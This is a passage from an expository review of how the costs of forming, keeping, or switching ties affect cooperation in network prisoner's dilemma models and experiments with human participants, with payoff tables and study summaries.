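In the main version of the model, only the player who searches bears the cost of a new tie, so the player they find always accepts. In another version, distant partners must both agree to the tie and both bear a cost. Global search then wins under all the conditions that Khoo and colleagues tested, because local players no longer receive ties from distant players at no cost.

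### The cost of being choosy

Partner choice can deter defectors only if enough players leave them. Where leaving is costly, natural selection may favour individuals who put up with bad partners.

Choosiness is worthwhile when the inequality for leaving holds. If F is 5 and the other values are as before, leaving a defector for one new draw brings a net gain of 20*x* − 5. A choosy player gets this gain only when its current partner is a defector, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. Its average advantage over a player that never leaves is therefore (1 − *x*)(20*x* − 5) per new partnership.

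| Share of candidates who cooperate, *x* | Gain from leaving a defector | Average advantage of being choosy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.625 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 14.8 | 0.15 |

Choosiness has the largest advantage when cooperators and defectors are both common. If cooperators are rare, a replacement isn't worth the cost of forming a new link. If nearly everyone cooperates, the advantage almost disappears, as Akçay argued, so even a small additional cost, such as the time spent checking on partners, could outweigh it.

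In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (2008), the biologist John McNamara and co-authors simulated individuals that inherited both a level of cooperativeness and a level of choosiness, the least cooperation they would accept from a partner. An individual that rejected a partner bore the cost of looking for another. Cooperation and choosiness could drive each other upwards, because choosy individuals found good partners and generous individuals kept them.

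Cooperation stayed low when mutation produced too few stingy individuals for the benefit of choosiness to outweigh its cost. Longer lives favoured cooperation, because individuals had more time to benefit from a good partner after bearing the cost of finding one.

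## What people do when partners are free and when they cost money

The predictions so far come from models whose players either calculate their best move or copy other players. People do some of both, and they also return favours and bear grudges. Researchers have paid volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma with partners they can keep or leave. In most of these experiments, ties are free. A few charge players for a new partner, for information about one, or for every tie they have.

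### Free ties and the defectors nobody cut off

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when people could change partners often. It declined when they could change only occasionally, when their partners were fixed, and when the program reshuffled everyone's partners each round. However, the program chose at random which pairs could change their tie, and nobody could refuse a new partner.

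Wang and colleagues let people choose whom to approach and whom to drop. Each game had 24 people and 12 rounds. Everyone started with five partners and could see everyone else's actions in up to five previous rounds. Depending on the version, people could make one, three or five changes to their ties at a time, after every round, after every third round or only once, halfway through. Both people had to agree to a new tie, and a rejected proposal still counted as one of the proposer's changes.

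When people could change partners at least every third round, between 80% and 100% of them cooperated for most of the game, while cooperation with fixed partners declined steadily. In both cases, cooperation collapsed in the last few rounds. Even a single change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes raised it further, but with diminishing returns.

Ties were free, but a cooperator lost 1 point per round to each defecting partner, so cutting the tie would have raised the cooperator's score. People seldom did so. Cuts made up only 10% of all changes, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they received from defectors. Cooperators were still tied to one another more often than expected by chance, partly because they avoided new ties with defectors. Defectors also helped separate the two groups, since they were more than twice as likely to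 approach another defector as to approach a cooperator.

The limit on changes explains some of this, since adding a cooperator was the better use of a change. But in some groups almost everyone had a tie to everyone else by the fourth round, so there was hardly anyone left to add. Even so, when a few people began to defect later in the game, the cooperators around them started to defect too rather than cut them off.

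The payoffs may explain this. The table shows what a person gets per round from a partner who defects, under the original payoffs and under a second set that Wang and colleagues tried.

| Response to a defecting partner | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | −1 | −5 |
| Defect in return | 1 | −1 |
| Cut the tie | 0 | 0 |

Under the original payoffs, when a partner defects, defecting in return is better than leaving. People had to treat all their partners the same way, so defecting also earned them 7 points instead of 4 from each partner who still cooperated. Under the modified payoffs, leaving is the best response to a partner who defects.

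Wang and colleagues describe the change in payoffs as two conditions. A cooperator must lose more from a defecting partner (5 points) than they would gain from a new cooperating one (4 points), and two defectors must lose points by dealing with each other. When both conditions held, cutting ties rose to 22% of all changes to ties, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. In seven of the nine games with changeable ties, more than 90% of people cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. Letting people make up to 23 changes per round, enough to reconsider every possible partner, didn't noticeably raise cooperation further. This supports the view that the payoffs, not the limit on changes, had kept people from cutting ties.

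Only 108 people played in the 94 games, each about 21 times on average. Wang and colleagues allowed for this repeated play in their statistics, but people with so much practice may behave differently from newcomers.

### When ties change slowly or quickly

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, used a much larger pool of 1,529 people, each of whom took part once, in 90 networks averaging 17 members. A cooperator paid 50 units for each partner, who received 100. Two cooperators therefore gained 50 each from their tie, while a cooperator with a defecting partner lost 50. People again had to treat all their partners the same way. The game lasted 15 rounds, but they didn't know that in advance.

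After each round, the program picked some of the possible pairs at random and let one person in each pair decide whether the two would have a tie. That person knew what the other had just done. The researchers tried nine rates, from 0% of pairs to 100%, with ten networks each. In a group of 17, each person makes on average a little less than one decision per round at a rate of 10%, and between five and six at 70%.

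About 65% of people cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best at a rate of 70% and declined at much lower rates and at 100%. Shirado and colleagues emphasize this rise and fall across rates more than the exact rate at which cooperation peaked.

At every rate above zero, people eventually formed between 60% and 70% of all possible ties. While they were short of partners, they often accepted people who had just defected, even though each such tie cost a cooperator 50 units per round. Once they had enough partners, they turned down more defectors and cut more of their ties to them. At a rate of 10%, the network took until the ninth round to reach that density, so people were unselective for more than half the game. Cooperators gradually acquired defecting partners, and those who had more were more likely to start defecting.

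Theory predicts that people accept known defectors when ties are free and being cheated costs nothing. Here, people accepted them even though being cheated did cost something. Shirado and colleagues suggest that cooperators hoped to persuade the defectors to cooperate. People may also accept a partner they doubt because they can leave later. Carrillo and Gaduh found this tendency in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, using a six-player game in which ties required mutual consent. Players usually made the choice that paid best immediately, but mistakes were more common when they led to extra ties that a player could later remove alone.

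The fall in cooperation at the highest rates probably depends on the rule for forming ties. In this experiment, a defector could restore a tie that a cooperator had cut, without the cooperator's consent. If defectors always do so, a cut lasts 20 rounds on average at a rate of 10%, which is longer than the game. It lasts about three rounds at 70% and two at 100%. Shirado and colleagues report that at the highest rates cooperators could not cut ties as fast as defectors restored them, so some gave up and defected too.

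Wang and colleagues required mutual consent and found no such fall at high rates. But their experiment also gave people more information and let them choose freely whom to approach, so consent may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Charging for a new partner

In all these experiments, people could replace a partner for free. *Costs for switching partners reduce network dynamics but not cooperative behaviour* (Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann, 2014) charged them for it. The study recruited 400 students in Germany and split them into groups of ten. Each student started with three partners, the maximum allowed, and played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The payoffs per partner and round were as follows.

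| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | €0.25 | −€0.10 |
| **Player defects** | €0.40 | €0.00 |

Ten groups had fixed partners. In the other 30, people could end any partnership after each round at no charge. A replacement was free in ten of these groups, cost €0.10 in ten and cost €0.50 in ten. The program chose replacements at random from people who also had an empty place. People received free replacements automatically, but they could decline to buy one when there was a charge. An empty place earned nothing, the same as mutual defection.

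Each person made a separate choice for each partner. The researchers took this design from an earlier experiment by Fehl, van der Post and Semmann. In that experiment, reported in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (2011), people cooperated more when they could end partnerships.

Only the higher price should stop people from cheating and moving on. Someone who cheats a new cooperator every round earns €0.40 minus the price of the next partner. At the lower price that leaves €0.30, more than the €0.25 from steady cooperation, but at the higher price the cheater loses €0.10. Two rounds of mutual cooperation also repay the higher price, so it should not keep a victim from leaving if they have many rounds left and a fair chance of finding a cooperator. Bednarik and colleagues nevertheless expected a price to reduce cooperation overall, because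 it would make people slower to leave.

As predicted, people cut fewer ties when replacements cost €0.10 than when they were free, and fewer still when they cost €0.50. At €0.50 they cut only 2.5% of existing ties, so the network barely changed. Most of the ties they cut were to defectors, 83% when replacements were free and 91% at €0.50. Partners who both cooperated almost never separated, and at €0.50 they did so only once in 4,706 cases.

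Cooperation was still significantly higher in all three changeable networks than in the fixed one, and it did not differ significantly among the three. People in the network that hardly changed cooperated about 20% more than people in the fixed one.

### Why the price didn't reduce cooperation

*Costly partner switching in human social networks reduces linking* (2013), a conference poster on the same experiment, concludes that the option to quit is enough to sustain cooperation, whatever a new partner costs. People at the higher price rarely quit, so sorting into better partnerships can't explain why they cooperated more. They may have cooperated because their partners could leave.

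The design made that threat unusually strong. Leaving a persistent defector was free, and a person who never bought a replacement was no worse off than in mutual defection. The defector, however, lost a partner who might have cooperated and had to pay to find another. Charging people to end a tie, rather than to form one, could have a very different effect.

People chose separately for each partner, so instead of cutting a tie to someone who had cheated, they could defect against that partner and keep cooperating with the other two. When a tie to a defector survived, people defected against that partner in the next round 65% of the time if replacements were free, 75% at the lower price and 72% at the higher one. Only the difference between free replacements and the lower price was significant, but it suggests that some people retaliated when leaving became less attractive. People in the fixed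 groups could also retaliate and still cooperated less, so retaliation alone doesn't explain the result. It may explain how cooperation survived even though people cut so few ties. A price on new partners might reduce cooperation more where people have to treat all partners alike, as in most of the models.

The price may also have discouraged people who meant to cheat. Newly matched partners cooperated more at the higher price than when replacements were free. Someone who paid €0.50 for a partner and cheated once got back only €0.40, so buying a partner made sense mainly for people who hoped to stay with them, much as in the models of gifts.

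Finally, the sample may have been too small to show a modest fall in cooperation. People in the same group influence one another, so the researchers treated each group as a single observation, which left ten per price. Their test compared every group in one treatment with every group in another, for 100 pairings. When they compared free replacements with either price, one treatment had more cooperation in 58 pairings and the other in 42. To be significant, the split had to be at least 77 to 23, and wider still after correction for the number of tests. The split between fixed and free-replacement groups was 96 to 4. The test would have detected a price effect close to that size, but the data cannot rule out a moderate one.

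The experiment also could not test the main way that costs helped cooperation in the simulations of Hanaki and colleagues. There, costs stopped agents from building up dozens of ties, but participants in the experiment could have at most three partners.

### When some ties can't end

A tie that nobody can cut is like one that costs too much to leave. In *The strength of dynamic ties*, Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018) studied networks that contained both fixed and changeable ties. Each of 20 networks, with 334 students in total, played 12 rounds with only fixed ties, 12 with only changeable ties and 12 with a mixture, in random order. In the mixture, about half the ties were fixed, and people knew which ones. After every third round, people could replace one partner if the tie was changeable. As in the German experiment, they made a separate choice for each partner.

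In half the networks, people choosing a new partner could see how often each candidate had cooperated. The table shows cooperation in the last three rounds.

| | Without candidates' records | With candidates' records |
|---|---|---|
| All ties changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Mixture of fixed and changeable ties | 86% | 90% |
| All ties fixed | 70% | 73% |

Within the mixed networks, people cooperated 88.5% of the time in changeable ties and 81.1% in fixed ones. Even in the fixed ties, they cooperated more than people in networks where every tie was fixed. The threat of leaving can't fully explain the difference, since a partner in a fixed tie had no way to leave.

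Relative to fully fixed networks, cooperation in the fixed ties was just as high when candidates' records were hidden, which suggests that people weren't treating their fixed partners well to protect their reputation with future partners. Harrell and colleagues think that cooperation spilled over from one type of tie to the other. It rose in both after each opportunity to change partners, and people who had just lost a partner cooperated more with everyone they had left, though only in the following round.

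If the same happens with prices, people may cooperate even in partnerships that are very expensive to leave, as long as they have others that are cheap to leave. Harrell and colleagues propose testing this by varying the cost of breaking each tie.

### Charging for information

Researchers disagree about whether people can sustain cooperation by changing partners if they know nothing about the candidates. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, reported that people can. A reply, *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), objects that participants in that experiment had some information about others, and points to an earlier treatment without any, in which cooperation declined rapidly. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* reports that when people had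 no information about new partners, being able to change partners raised cooperation only among "prosocials", people who tend to care about what others get.

In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) charged people for this information. Six groups of 20 students in Switzerland each played two games of 15 rounds, with each student starting with four partners. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points and mutual defection paid 0. A student who defected against a cooperator gained 20, and the cooperator lost 10. Each round, students chose one action for all their partners. They could then drop a partner or ask for a new one, whom the program picked at random. Before accepting, either student in the proposed pair could pay to learn what the other had just done. Forming and cutting ties were both free.

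| Price per candidate | Cooperation in the last five rounds | Average number of partners at the end | Cooperators who checked a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 75% | About 6 | 95% |
| 4 points | 57% | About 5 | Just under 80% |
| 8 points | 38% | Fewer than 4 | About 60% |

When information about potential partners cost money, mostly cooperators paid for it. Defectors almost stopped checking, because they gained from pairing with a cooperator and lost nothing from pairing with another defector. With fewer checks, defectors also found partners more easily, which weakened everyone's reason to cooperate.

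Antonioni and colleagues argue that it made sense for a cooperator to pay, since even 8 points is less than the 10 it loses to a defector. But a cooperator could also accept a stranger without checking and leave after one round if the stranger defected. If a share *x* of candidates cooperate, this trial costs 10(1 − *x*) points on average. Information is cheaper only when

*x* < 1 − price/10.

Checking is better at a price of 4 if fewer than 60% of candidates cooperate, and at a price of 8 if fewer than 20% do. This calculation somewhat understates the value of information, because dropping a partner used up the only change a person could make that round. Still, cooperators who stopped paying 8 points were not necessarily making a mistake, even though stopping made defection safer for others.

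The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had few groups. If the researchers divided them equally among the prices, they tested each price with only two groups, each playing twice. At a price of 4, some games ended with a large majority of cooperators and others with mostly defectors, so the average of 57% describes neither outcome well.

This result conflicts with the simulations of Hanaki and colleagues, in which information about strangers reduced cooperation because defectors no longer met successful cooperators to copy. People in this experiment never saw their partners' earnings, so they had little chance to copy successful players. But they could anticipate that others would refuse them if they defected, which the simulated players never do.

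### Charging for every tie

*Coordination and Cooperation Problems in Network Good Production* (2010) reports an experiment in which the cost of ties comes closer to a maintenance cost. In groups of four, 212 people in the Netherlands decided how much to invest and with whom to form ties. Ties required mutual consent, and each person could have up to three. Investments were worth more to people whose partners also invested, as when two experts combine what they know. Every round began without any ties and lasted 90 to 120 seconds. People could change their ties and investments throughout the round, but what they earned and what they paid for ties depended only on the ties and investments in place at the end.

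The researchers charged each partner 10, 30 or 50 points per tie. The table shows what each person would earn in different situations. "Self-interested" means that nobody could gain by changing only their own investment, and "cooperative" means that everyone invests the larger amount that is best for the group.

| Charge per tie | No ties | One tie each, self-interested | Three ties each, self-interested | Three ties each, cooperative |
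|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 86 | 160 | 258 |
| 30 | 72 | 66 | 100 | 198 |
| 50 | 72 | 46 | 40 | 138 |

At a charge of 10, every step towards a complete network is profitable. At 30, a complete network is still better than no ties, but the first pair to form a tie loses money unless others follow. At 50, a complete network is profitable only if people cooperate, and this is the case where, in theory, only cooperative partnerships should last.

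| Charge per tie | Groups with a complete network | Groups with no ties | Groups with some cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| 30 | 55% | 23% | 11% |
| 50 | 1% | 91% | 1% |

The researchers counted a group as cooperating if at least two people with a tie invested more than the self-interested amount and both gained from it. At the highest charge, five of the six complete networks met this test, compared with 41 of 391 at the lowest charge. The charge filtered out uncooperative networks, as the theory predicts, but mostly by leaving people with no ties at all, and the number of cooperating groups fell from 43 to 6.

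Cooperation was also more common when people could see what others invested, as they could in 75 of the 95 cooperating groups. A high charge might do less harm in groups that already have ties, since the groups in this experiment had to build a whole network within two minutes. The game also differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because a partner who invests selfishly still contributes something, whereas a defector takes and gives nothing.

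### Costs that these experiments leave out

Two more recent experiments let people choose their ties but did not vary what ties cost. *Strategic formation of collaborative networks* (2021) varied how much people knew about others' behaviour, which strongly affected how much they contributed and how many ties they formed, although the initial rise in ties faded quickly. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022) describes an experiment with no explicit cost for forming, keeping or removing a tie, and proposes adding one in future work.

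The experiment by Sohn and colleagues comes closest to testing a maintenance cost in a prisoner's dilemma, but both of its versions used a charge that rose steeply with the number of ties. None of the experiments above compares free ties with a flat charge per tie in a prisoner's dilemma where people choose their own degree. They also don't test what happens when ending a tie costs money, a gap that Antonioni and colleagues point out, giving contracts as an example.

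The game that Wang and colleagues used would suit a test of a flat charge on each tie. If a tie cost *h* points per round, a cooperator would get 4 − *h* from a cooperating partner and lose 1 + *h* to a defecting one, while two defectors would get 1 − *h* each. Both of their conditions for cutting ties hold if *h* is between 1.5 and 4. At a charge of 2, for example, a cooperator gains 2 from a cooperating partner and loses 3 to a defecting one, and two defectors lose 1 each. People should then cut off defectors, as they did under the modified payoffs. But those payoffs left the reward for mutual cooperation at 4 points. A charge of 2 would halve that reward, so people might not work as hard to keep a cooperating partner.
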